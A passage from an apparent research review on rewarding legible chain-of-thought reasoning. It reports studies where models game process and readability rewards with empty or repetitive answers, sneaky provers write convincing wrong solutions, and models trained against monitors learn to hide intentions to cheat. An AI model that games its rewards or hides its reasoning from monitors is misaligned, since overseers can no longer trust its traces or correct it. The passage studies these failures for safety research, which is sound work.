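However, the minimum only delayed the problem in runs that used step scores alone. From about step 270, the model began to answer maths problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every such run and call it inevitable with scorers that read from left to right. Such a scorer grades "Thank you." without access to what follows, so it finds no mistake even when no solution comes. The Qwen scorer in *Reward Under Attack* came to reward a single stock sentence in the same way. The most effective remedy was the small set of 800 problems with known answers, since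 an empty response can't earn a reward for correctness.

A different flaw produced solutions with only one step. To calculate advantages, Cheng and colleagues at first subtracted the other responses' average reward per step from the reward for each step. A response with more steps therefore lost more in total. The model stopped leaving blank lines, so the program that split its text into steps counted the whole solution as one step. One such response worked through a geometry problem at length and ended with √545, when the correct answer was 30. They removed this incentive by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by a fixed maximum length.

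Rahman and colleagues saw the same behaviour with a reward that divided each step's score by the number of steps. Ten correct steps earned 0.1 each, but a single correct step earned 1, so the model put whole solutions inside one pair of step tags. In both studies, the reward depended on a count that the model could change by moving its line breaks or tags. This behaviour makes the reasoning less readable, because text without breaks is harder to follow.

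### Repetition and the limits of detecting it

Repetition can undermine training even when the reward includes correctness. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that also rewarded right answers. Around training step 361, some responses that the answer checker accepted became long and highly repetitive. By step 365, accuracy had collapsed. A response can repeat itself hundreds of times and still contain the right answer, so rewarding the answer also rewarded the repetition.

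They tried to fix this with a repetition score, based on how much of the text recurred word for word, and gave no correctness reward to responses that scored above 0.2. This didn't help much, because the model switched to near-synonyms and repeated the same content. The process reward model might have detected this repetition, but its training data contained no examples of it.

A judge that compares a model's reasoning with a human's can also wrongly reward repetition. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers to a question, write criticisms of them and choose the better one. A separate language model scored the criticisms by how well they matched a person's.

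Their first version of this score used recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. Extra criticisms cannot lower recall, so the model wrote far too many, and its benchmark performance got worse. They then switched to F1, which also takes into account the share of the model's points that match the human's. This worked better, but late in a long training run the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its responses became excessively long, and its choices between answers got worse as its criticism score rose.

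Averaging may explain this result as well. If one of the model's four criticisms matches the human's, a quarter of its points are good. Repeating that criticism twelve more times raises the share to 13 out of 16, or 81%, if the scorer counts copies. Wang and colleagues changed the scorer's instructions so that it first checks for repeated arguments, but they give no result for this change when they describe it. A language model should at least be better at spotting near-synonyms than a program that looks for matching words.

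Despite these problems, using a human reference made judges more accurate in a test with 49 examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a criticism was sound 73% of the time when asked directly, and 92% of the time when it compared the core arguments with a human's. For the much cheaper GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 27% to 73%. Judges seem to be considerably better at comparing two texts than at deciding whether a single text is right, although 49 examples are too few to measure the difference precisely.

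Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, also use references, and their reward comes closer to a reward for readable form. They train 3-billion-parameter models to answer questions about charts. Part of the reward measures how similar the model's reasoning is to a reference explanation written by a larger model, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. Responses also get a fixed bonus if their length falls between two limits, so filler beyond the upper limit loses reward. GRPO's scaling is limited too, dividing by the standard deviation only when it is greater than 1 so that small differences aren't magnified. These precautions are sensible, but a similarity score probably can't distinguish a sound step from a faulty one written in the same style. Reference explanations are also hardest to get for problems that nobody has solved.

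### A line count that did not cause padding

A crude reward for form doesn't always lead to padding. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 reward functions for grade-school maths. They added each one to three fixed rewards for format and correct answers, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps. The most successful function counted lines of reasoning, and gave 3 points for three or more, 2 for two and 1 for one, and deducted 1 for none.

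A reward for line count looks very easy to exploit, and Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether the model had done so. Its solutions averaged 6.1 lines, about twice as many as it needed for the full reward. Correct solutions had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a higher density of arithmetic. Adding empty lines to collect the reward would not explain why the correct solutions were longer. Accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 43.8% for the three fixed rewards alone, but this somewhat overstates the benefit of the line-count reward because the researchers picked the best of 50 functions using the same test questions.

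The result is reassuring about this reward, but the reward left little room for padding. The program ignored blank lines, and the reward stopped rising at three lines. The line count could therefore push the model to show some working, but would stop affecting it once every solution in a group had at least three lines. Laban and colleagues used caps for a similar reason when they rewarded simpler news stories. A stronger test would remove the cap, or compare the text with that of a model trained without the line count.

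Some of the other functions show that rewards for form can fail badly without any padding. One that rewarded reasoning within a certain range of lengths lowered the model's F1 score (which here combines correct answers with usable formatting) to 0.172, from 0.609 with the three fixed rewards alone. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute this failure, and two others like it, to heavy penalties that applied whether or not the answer was right, and that dominated training before the model had found any good solutions. A length limit can prevent padding, but a harsh one may do more damage than padding would.

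### How much of this applies to readability?

None of these studies rewarded a judge's readability score. Tiwari et al., Rahman et al. and Cheng et al. used scorers that were supposed to measure correctness, and Wang et al. rewarded agreement with human criticism. The line count and the similarity score in *Chart-RVR* concern the form of the reasoning, but neither measures whether a reader could follow it.

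If a judge rates the readability of each step and the ratings are averaged, a model can make up for one baffling step with twelve simple ones. Averages work this way whatever the scores measure. A judge that gives one score to the whole trace, as Emmons and colleagues' does, avoids this problem, and a developer can instruct it to mark down repetition. But Rahman and colleagues' scorer had trouble with long solutions, and reasoning traces can be much longer than the solutions in that study.

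Empty answers are also likely to carry over. "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." is readable, and so is a tidy plan with no calculations. A correctness reward should discourage both on problems the model can solve. But on problems where every attempt fails, only the readability score counts, so a short, clear evasion could score higher than an honest but muddled attempt.

Other parts of the evidence apply less well to readability judges. Unlike a scorer of correctness, a readability judge is supposed to ignore mistakes, so the developer has to rely on the correctness reward to discourage fluent ones. Padding is also harder to define. The 39-step solution about number bases was wasteful for a scorer of correctness, but some students would find it easier to follow than the 19-step one. A developer would need to find out whether the extra steps help a reader, for example with the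 test that Roytburg and colleagues ran on weaker models. The developer could also train the judge against a model whose task is to mislead it, which the next section covers.

### Can a judge tell which steps matter?

A judge could resist padding much better if it could tell from the text which steps affect the final answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du and colleagues used their restart test to check this on maths problems, mostly with small Qwen3 models. They restarted 50 times per step and counted a step as consequential if they were 95% confident that it changed the probability of the trace's final answer by more than ten percentage points. Such steps are rare, and in the main data from the smallest model only 1.8% of steps qualified.

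The best judge that rated steps from the text alone, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allows. Du and colleagues also trained models specifically for the task, called critics, which were much better at finding the steps that mattered in solutions with a wrong final answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that a critic rated most important, 55–60% were consequential, close to the maximum of about 61%.

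When the final answer was right, the same figure was only 8–16%, against a ceiling of 72%. Larger critics did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text may not contain much of the missing information. The good results on wrong answers may also be partly an artefact, because the consequential step in those solutions was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to find without understanding the reasoning.

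Sometimes no step in a trace is consequential in this sense. In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of the traces contained such a step. The prompt had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began. A readability judge would have no reason to give a lower score to traces that lacked a consequential step.

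Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still leave the probability of the final answer unchanged, so the other 98% of steps in the maths solutions were not necessarily padding. If a model always works out a certain part of a problem correctly, writing that part down makes the final answer no more likely, but a reader would be lost without it. A penalty on inconsequential steps would therefore remove much of the explanation along with the filler. It would also take a great deal of compute, since reasoning models' traces can run to hundreds of steps and each step needs 50 restarts.

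## Can readable reasoning be rewarded without losing accuracy?

A developer can make a judge harder to exploit by training it against a model that tries to fool it, as OpenAI researchers did in 2024. People found the resulting solutions easier to check, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. In 2026, researchers reduced or removed this loss of accuracy in small models, either by judging a separate explanation instead of the reasoning or by building the reward differently.

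### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. Accuracy rose, but the model started to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They judged solutions from before training reliably, but were slower and made more mistakes with later ones, mostly on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

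The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which estimated whether the prover's solutions were correct. The researchers prompted the prover to be either helpful, writing correct solutions that would convince the verifier, or sneaky, writing wrong solutions that would convince it. In each round, they trained the verifier on correct and wrong solutions from the provers so far, then trained the prover against it.

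The reward that worked best depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the batch:

| Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Right, V′ above 0 | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, V′ above 0 | −V′ | V′ |
| Right or wrong, V′ of 0 or less | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover therefore loses 1 point for a right answer that convinces the verifier less than average, but only 0.2 for a wrong answer with a V′ of 0.2. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness ahead of correctness on purpose, because training went worse with a reward that put correctness first. They suspect that with that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

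Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as before training, and the model solved far more problems. As the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, contractors caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The sneaky role seems to matter. Another version rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether its answer was right or wrong. Retraining the verifier on the results generally made it harder to exploit, but a similarly flawed pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's compute but was unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions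 were accurate but hard to read.

Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's drop in accuracy a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put it at about 20 points. The helpful prover reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

That figure may be too high. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell at the end of each round, possibly because it was the same model as the sneaky prover with a different prompt. And the prover had to solve the problem and convince the verifier in a single text. The researchers suggest letting one model reason without having to be readable and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

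### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator earns reward for convincing the verifier, but only if it keeps the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator, which also sees the correct answer, tries to write a convincing solution that ends in a wrong answer.

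The solver and translators were Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. On grade-school maths, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was bound to be almost the same. A program that copied the answer would have matched the solver's accuracy exactly. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured.

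The advantage over the ordinary game is probably smaller than the 22.3% suggests. Kim and Lee ran their own version of that game, with different models and several changes to the training. They stopped it after four rounds, compared with eight for the translator, because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Their prover also had to write its proof without reasoning first, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of the low score. A fairer comparison would let the prover reason freely and apply the verifier's score only to the proof that follows.

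One of their examples raises doubts about the translations. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator gave the 42 and the 126, left out the addition and wrote "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator gave the same two numbers and wrote "Answer: 126 books". A reader needs the missing addition to choose between the two answers, and the solver's original solution included it.

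Wrong solutions are another concern, since the solver fails on 43% of problems and the translator rewrites those solutions too. The reward was meant to discourage convincing versions of wrong answers. A translation that keeps the solver's answer but convinces the verifier less than average gets −2. One that convinces it more than average gets its normalised verifier score if the solver was right, or minus that score if the solver was wrong. But with four translations per problem, the normalised score can't exceed about 1.7, so a convincing translation of a wrong answer gets no worse than about −1.7. The translator therefore still does better by being convincing when the answer is wrong, and only the verifier is left to catch the error.

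Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution. They prompt the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does. If the solver guessed or took a shortcut, the translator could write a textbook derivation of the same answer and earn full reward. That may be fine for a student who wants a proof, but an overseer who wants to know how the solver reached its answer still has to read the solver's own trace, which is no more readable than before. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe legibility as letting a reader verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it".

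### Rewarding what the reasoning does

Another approach still rewards the original trace, but scores it by its effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposes two such measures.

Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after k tokens and make the model answer at once. They then compare pₖ, the probability it gives to its eventual answer, with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

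causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, causal importance is 0, because the model's answer was already set before it wrote anything. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 from then on, causal importance is about 0.27 (using logarithms to base 2). In their restart test, Du and colleagues instead let the model continue reasoning after each cut.

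Sufficiency measures whether the trace contains enough information to determine an answer. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if both attempts produce the same answer and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with some of its steps missing.

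Training only for correctness did not reliably improve the causal importance or sufficiency of the reasoning. Across 40 reasoning tasks, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters became more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, the model was about 5 points less accurate than one trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

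Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues then added each measure to the correctness reward. Both measures improved, and accuracy matched that of correctness-only training. A model could raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its trace, so they also rescored the traces with any paraphrase of the question removed. Sufficiency still improved, which resolved most of this concern.

A later test was less favourable. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on those and five new kinds. They gave the extra rewards only for correct answers. They also put hints in the prompts and recorded how often the trace acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer.

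| Reward | Accuracy, trained puzzles | Accuracy, new puzzles | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 34.5% | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| With causal importance | 32.5% | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| With sufficiency | 31.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| With reordering | 34.5% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The causal-importance reward lowered accuracy by 2 points on familiar puzzles and almost 8 on new ones. It also made the reasoning worse, shrinking traces from an average of 1,890 tokens to 316 and reducing the share of informative steps from 52% to 31%. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to omit useful information, so that its answer became closer to a guess and changed more easily when they cut the trace.

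A related weakness is that the formula gives a higher reward when the useful information comes later in the trace. In the example above, the probability rose halfway through and the score was 0.27. If the trace had contained nothing useful until its last line, the score would have been about 0.53.

The model trained for sufficiency seems to have gained 2 points on new puzzles, but this result is fragile. When the researchers sampled many answers to each question, it averaged 40.9%, compared with 44.2% for the model trained only for correctness. A judge also found the sufficiency-trained model's reasoning and answer both correct less often, 15.3% of the time compared with 18.8%.

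The last row of the table is the researchers' own reward. They shuffle the lines of a trace and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes, according to a frozen copy of the starting model. Shuffling keeps every line, so the model can't raise its score just by leaving information out. Compared with a model rewarded only for correctness, the model trained with this reward wrote traces of about the same length and acknowledged more hints. It was also 5 points more accurate, but that lead shrank to 1.6 points with many samples per question.

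It also had side effects. The model gave in to hints more often, with a sycophancy rate of 21.8% compared with 13.9%. On a test of questions with no known answer, it declined to answer less often, 4.0% of the time compared with 7.6%. A trace whose lines depend on their order also isn't necessarily easy to follow, and the researchers did not test whether readers could follow the traces.

### Adding rewards or normalising them separately

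The way a developer combines a readability score with a correctness score can also reduce accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that GRPO loses information because it adds the rewards together before normalising them. Suppose a model writes two solutions, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If one solution earns 0 points, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns 1 point or 2.

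Their method normalises each reward separately, multiplies each result by its weight and adds them. In the second case the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41, so earning both points counts for more than earning one. A small weight also has a small effect again, so with a weight of 0.2, the most readable of the four wrong answers in the earlier example gets an advantage of 0.27 instead of 1.34. Liu and colleagues finish by rescaling the advantages across the whole batch, which would undo the benefit if nearly every group contained only right answers or only wrong ones.

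Separate normalisation can also give readability more influence. In the earlier mixed group, it lowers the advantage of the least readable right answer from 0.94 to 0.67. A developer who switches methods would need to choose the weight again.

In tests on tool use, maths and coding, Liu and colleagues found that separate normalisation worked better than ordinary GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation did not work as well, because the model failed to learn the required format in the tool-use test. They also warn that a model may optimise for an easy reward whatever its weight, and recommend giving that reward only when the model has met the harder goal. This would mean scoring readability only in traces that lead to correct answers.

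The danger grows with the number of scores that GRPO normalises together. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), adding a small reward for predicting what would happen next made training collapse in models that act in many steps. GRPO pooled up to 200 steps at a time, and an advantage can reach about 14 in a pool that size, compared with 1.5 in a pool of four. The collapse happened at every weight tested for the added reward, and changing that weight tenfold had no consistent effect on the advantages. A readability reward that scores each step of a long trace could have the same problem.

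In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining rewards on questions about where things are in images. As they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for correctness, accuracy rose from 57.7% to about 65%, but the share of answers that contradicted the reasoning rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the model concluded "lamp" in its reasoning but answered "box". They therefore added a consistency reward, for which a judge decides whether the answer follows from the reasoning. In some versions, they also rewarded accurate descriptions of the image.

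| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Extra rewards added to the total | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Extra rewards multiplied in | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Normalised separately, consistency only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Normalised separately, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Normalised separately, adjustable weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Normalising the rewards separately gave the best results on both measures, but simply adding them came close to the accuracy of the correctness-only reward and removed most of the inconsistency. The runs also differ in which image rewards they include, so the normalisation may not explain the whole difference between 65.0% and 67.2%. The judge used for these measurements was a different model from the training judge, so the trained model is less likely to have merely learned to score well with one judge.

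The adjustable weights limit over-optimisation much as a cap on the reward does. Each weight rises while the average score is below a target (0.95 for consistency) and falls once the score passes it.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* separates the two goals more completely. The researchers cut a model's trace at three points and have three other models continue from each cut. The first model earns reward each time one of them reaches its answer, even if that answer is wrong. They then train it for correctness by a different method, imitation of correct final answers, which leaves the reasoning text out of the calculation. Averaged over four reasoning benchmarks, the results for Qwen3-14B were:

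| Training | Accuracy | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 93.2 |
| Reward for agreement only | 48.1% | 94.7 |
| Reward for correctness only | 54.0% | 91.1 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 93.2 |
| Agreement by reward, correctness by imitation | 53.0% | 94.1 |

Adding the rewards together left the model less accurate than before training. The paper attributes this to a conflict between the goals, but the reward weights may also have contributed. Its formula gives up to 9 points for agreement and only 3 for a right answer. Training on the goals separately recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the model was still a point less accurate than one trained on correctness alone.

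### Does the loss come from the goal or the reward?

Some goals lower accuracy because they take away something the model needs, as when a small Llama model had to reason in Ukrainian instead of English. Rewarding readability could do the same on problems where the model has to try several approaches and abandon most of them. A trace that records every attempt is hard to follow, but the model may not reach the answer if it leaves them out. Rewarding the readability of a separate explanation avoids this loss of accuracy, but it leaves the working as hard to read as before.

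But some of that untidy text is unnecessary. After separate training for agreement and correctness, Qwen3-14B used fewer phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" on all four benchmarks, and its average accuracy rose.

When two rewards with the same aim lead to very different accuracy, the lower accuracy is more likely due to the reward than to the aim. The causal-importance and reordering rewards are both meant to make the answer depend on the reasoning, yet accuracy on new puzzles differed by almost 13 points between them. A developer who had tried only the causal-importance reward could easily have concluded that the aim itself reduces accuracy.

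The 20-point legibility tax probably has both causes. The goal, as Kirchner and colleagues set it up, required the prover to work out the answer in the same text that it used to convince the verifier. But their reward also scored some convincing wrong answers above unconvincing right ones, and the helpful prover shared its weights with a model they were training to give wrong answers. Separating these causes would require training the same model with several rewards and comparing accuracy at the same level of human understanding, which none of the 2026 experiments measured.

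A small loss of accuracy is also weak evidence if the task hardly requires reasoning. On the image questions, the original Qwen model scored 64.2% when it answered without reasoning, only 3 points below the best result in the table. Making the trace consistent could not have lowered accuracy much there, because the model could do nearly as well with no trace. The puzzles are a better test, and on the hardest versions of the new ones, the reordering reward still scored higher than rewarding correctness only, 22.2% to 18.8%. But these are small models and short problems. If rewarding readability unavoidably causes a large loss of accuracy, that loss is most likely to appear on problems that a model can solve only by reasoning at length.

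## When does rewarding readable reasoning make it misleading?

Readable reasoning can still be useless to an overseer if it leaves out what led to the answer or describes something other than what the model did.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found both problems in one set of experiments. They trained three open models with deliberately wrong rewards that applied only to the final output. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write answers up to three times as long as the limit, while their traces mostly discussed how to stay within it. In a programming task, training rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others, and some traces shrank to short phrases such as "Output code".

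By the end of training, an average of 87% of outputs did what the faulty reward favoured instead of what the task required. A monitor model that read the traces flagged only 18% of these. Yan and Hewitt did not reward readability, so their results don't show what a readability reward would do. But a trace such as "Output code", or a sensible discussion of a word limit that the model then ignores, can be readable without revealing that the model will follow the faulty reward.

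### Readable but empty, readable but wrong

Emmons and colleagues score coverage as well as legibility, to catch traces that leave out reasoning. A trace gets 4 for coverage if it contains all the reasoning a user would need to arrive at the model's output, and 0 if it contains none. When they deleted steps from good traces, coverage scores fell but legibility scores often stayed high.

Legibility and coverage scores can also diverge during training. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks whose rewards were easy to exploit. In the coding task, a program only had to pass two tests that the model could see. In the maths task, any negative number counted as correct. In the last task, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked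 proofs, and earned the reward for any statement that compiled, even a trivial one. After training on these rewards alone, the coding traces scored 4.00 for legibility and 0.81 for coverage, while the Lean traces scored 4.00 and 0.98.

Rewarding short reasoning has a milder effect of the same kind. In an earlier version of the paper, Anwar and colleagues cut the median length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces from 886 tokens to 256 without losing accuracy. On a 0-to-1 scale, legibility fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, but coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.74.

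A trace may also be uninformative because the model hardly needed it. Du and colleagues ran their restart test on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With reasoning mode on, the model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with the mode off.

Coverage is much worse at detecting misleading traces. In the maths task, Anwar and colleagues also trained a model with an extra reward for traces that a monitor judged honest. The model learned to write what looked like genuine working and then give an answer that exploited the loophole. The monitor became less accurate than without the extra reward, but coverage rose from 2.13 to 3.27 and legibility stayed at 3.95. Emmons and colleagues designed neither score to check whether a trace agrees with the answer, and they say this needs a separate evaluation.

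A better readability judge couldn't solve this problem, because a readability score depends only on the trace. If a model writes a clear plan for an honest program, the plan gets the same score whether the model then writes that program or one that cheats.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons monitoring fails: the trace lacks the relevant information, the information is there but hard to understand, or the monitor misjudges information that is clear. A readability reward can help when the information is hard to understand. It adds missing information only if clearer writing happens to bring it out, and it may remove some if the model learns to make the text easier to read by leaving things out.

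### Aligned, orthogonal or in conflict

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to predict when rewarding a model's reasoning will make that reasoning harder to monitor. It divides the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final output, and a text reward, which depends only on the chain of thought. The text reward affects which words the model writes, while the output reward affects the computation it carries out as it writes them.

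A reward for the reasoning text and a reward for the output are in conflict if text that scores well can't describe the computation needed for a high output reward. They are orthogonal if some text can both score well and describe that computation. They are aligned if writing text that scores well forces the model to do computation that also improves its output.

Suppose a model can pass its tests only by cheating, and a monitor penalises any mention of cheating in its reasoning. The reward for passing the tests then conflicts with the reward for the text, because a model that cheats and accurately describes what it is doing loses the text reward. A rule that the model must write in capital letters is orthogonal to the test reward, because the model can still say in capitals that it is going to cheat. A reward for sound steps in a derivation is aligned with the reward for a right answer if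 a model that writes sound steps is more likely to reach that answer.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework in two environments. In one, the model tracked a series of coin flips to work out the coin's final state, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model had to put a backdoor into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about it. Before training, they classified each pair of rewards as conflicting, orthogonal or aligned. Monitorability collapsed with conflicting rewards and stayed high with the other two types. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which may explain why some earlier attempts to produce hidden reasoning failed.

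These results support the framework, but both environments are artificial, and real rewards may be harder to classify. The definition of orthogonal also requires only that a high-scoring, accurate trace exists, not that training will find it. Kaufmann and colleagues rely on the observation that current models tend to write down what they are doing. A model without that tendency could write a misleading trace even under orthogonal rewards.

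A trace can also be inaccurate when the rewards don't conflict. Yan and Hewitt used no text reward, so the output reward had nothing to conflict with, yet their models' traces misled the monitor. The framework mainly concerns tasks where the model does essential computation in its trace, and a model doesn't need a trace to write too many words.

### How readability metrics fit the framework

Kaufmann and colleagues did not test the readability metrics covered in earlier sections, so most of what follows is inference.

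A language-consistency reward looks orthogonal for a model that reasons equally well in the target language, because the model can describe a mistake, a guess or a plan to cheat as easily in English as in a mixture of English and Chinese. The reward comes closer to conflict when the model can't do the useful computation in the target language. This probably happened with the small Llama model that solved more Ukrainian problems by switching to English. Its accuracy fell when a reward kept it in Ukrainian, which suggests that it mostly gave up the English computation instead of hiding it. A larger model might be able to do more of the computation internally and write a plausible Ukrainian account of it, but the language experiments did not test for this.

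Rules about sentence length or layout also look orthogonal, since a model can explain almost anything in short sentences. But in the coin-flip task, a penalty on total length made the model use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was reasoning about, and Kaufmann and colleagues classify this penalty as in conflict with the output reward. A readability score that favours brevity could have the same effect, especially on problems that require long reasoning.

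A perplexity reward penalises unusual text whatever it means, and an honest admission may be unusual. For example, a 1,000-token trace might include 20 tokens that admit to a shortcut. If the scoring model gives those tokens a typical probability of 0.05, and would give stock phrases in their place a probability of 0.3, the admission raises the trace's perplexity by about 4%. This penalty is small but consistent in direction, so a perplexity reward could weakly penalise content even though nobody meant it to.

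Judge scores are the hardest case because a language model may not apply its rubric perfectly. Under the legibility rubric that Emmons and colleagues use, a plain statement such as "I will skip the tests" should get full marks, so the reward from a perfect judge would be orthogonal to most output rewards. If the model gives slightly lower scores to traces that contain guesses, rule-breaking or harmful material, the readability reward partly penalizes unwelcome content.

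GRPO could make even a slight bias of this kind matter. If a model has learned to cheat reliably, all its answers to a question pass, and only the readability score distinguishes them. If half of the traces admit the shortcut and score 0.95, and the other half omit it and score 0.97, the usual division by the standard deviation gives the traces that admit it an advantage of −1 and the rest an advantage of 1. A developer could look for this bias before training by giving the judge pairs of equally clear traces that differ only in whether they admit something unwelcome.

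A judge may also prefer tidy reasoning, but some problems take many failed attempts to solve. The model could make these attempts without showing them in the trace and write up only the successful approach, rather than explore less and lose accuracy. That write-up might suit a student well but would mislead an overseer who wanted to know how uncertain the model had been.

### Penalising bad intentions

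The best-known evidence of conflict comes from a 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The paper begins by showing how useful a reasoning trace can be when training doesn't penalise it. GPT-4o monitored a frontier model for two widespread forms of cheating while the model was training on programming tasks. It caught 95% of cases when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions and outputs, but only 60% without the reasoning.

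They then trained a less advanced model, rewarding it only if it passed its tests and a monitor reading its reasoning did not flag it. Early in training, the model wrote more genuine solutions than a model trained without the monitor and cheated no more often. With more training, it learned to hide its intentions. It still cheated less overall than the other model, but at a significant rate, and by then the monitor caught almost none of the cheating.

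Baker and colleagues could see the change because they had built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating independently. The model would have looked well behaved from the monitor's results alone. The researchers point out that developers will often have no such independent check, and so may not know when to stop training. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with learned reward models.

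This experiment is strong evidence about penalties on the content of a trace, but only indirect evidence about readability rewards. The monitor penalised signs of an intention to cheat, however clearly the model expressed them. The model trained without the monitor was legible and open about cheating, so a pure readability reward would have given it no incentive to stop admitting it. The experiment applies to readability rewards to the extent that the judge's score also depends on content. It also shows that reasonable-looking text doesn't prove the reasoning is still informative after training.

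Baker and colleagues suggest that rewarding reasoning for legibility, as in prover-verifier games, might improve monitorability rather than harm it, but they leave this to future research.

### When a reward on the answer changes the reasoning

A developer can also change the reasoning without scoring it. Baker and colleagues anticipated that training final outputs to follow usage policies could affect the reasoning, because the same model weights produce both.

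A small experiment has since shown this kind of spillover. Researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on a puzzle about which objects activate a detector, and penalised it for using the word "detector" in its final answer. The word also became less common in the reasoning, which was not penalised, and in some runs it disappeared from there entirely. Besides the shared weights, a likely reason is that the model writes its answer after its reasoning. If a trace without the word tends to lead to an answer without it, training reinforces both. Using separate models for the reasoning and the answer sometimes preserved the word in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs.

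If training penalises a model for admitting a shortcut in its final answer, the model could stop admitting it in its reasoning too. Rewarding polished final answers could also make the reasoning more polished, even without a readability reward. But training on answers evidently doesn't fully carry over to reasoning, since Jose found models that wrote gibberish in their reasoning and then gave coherent answers.

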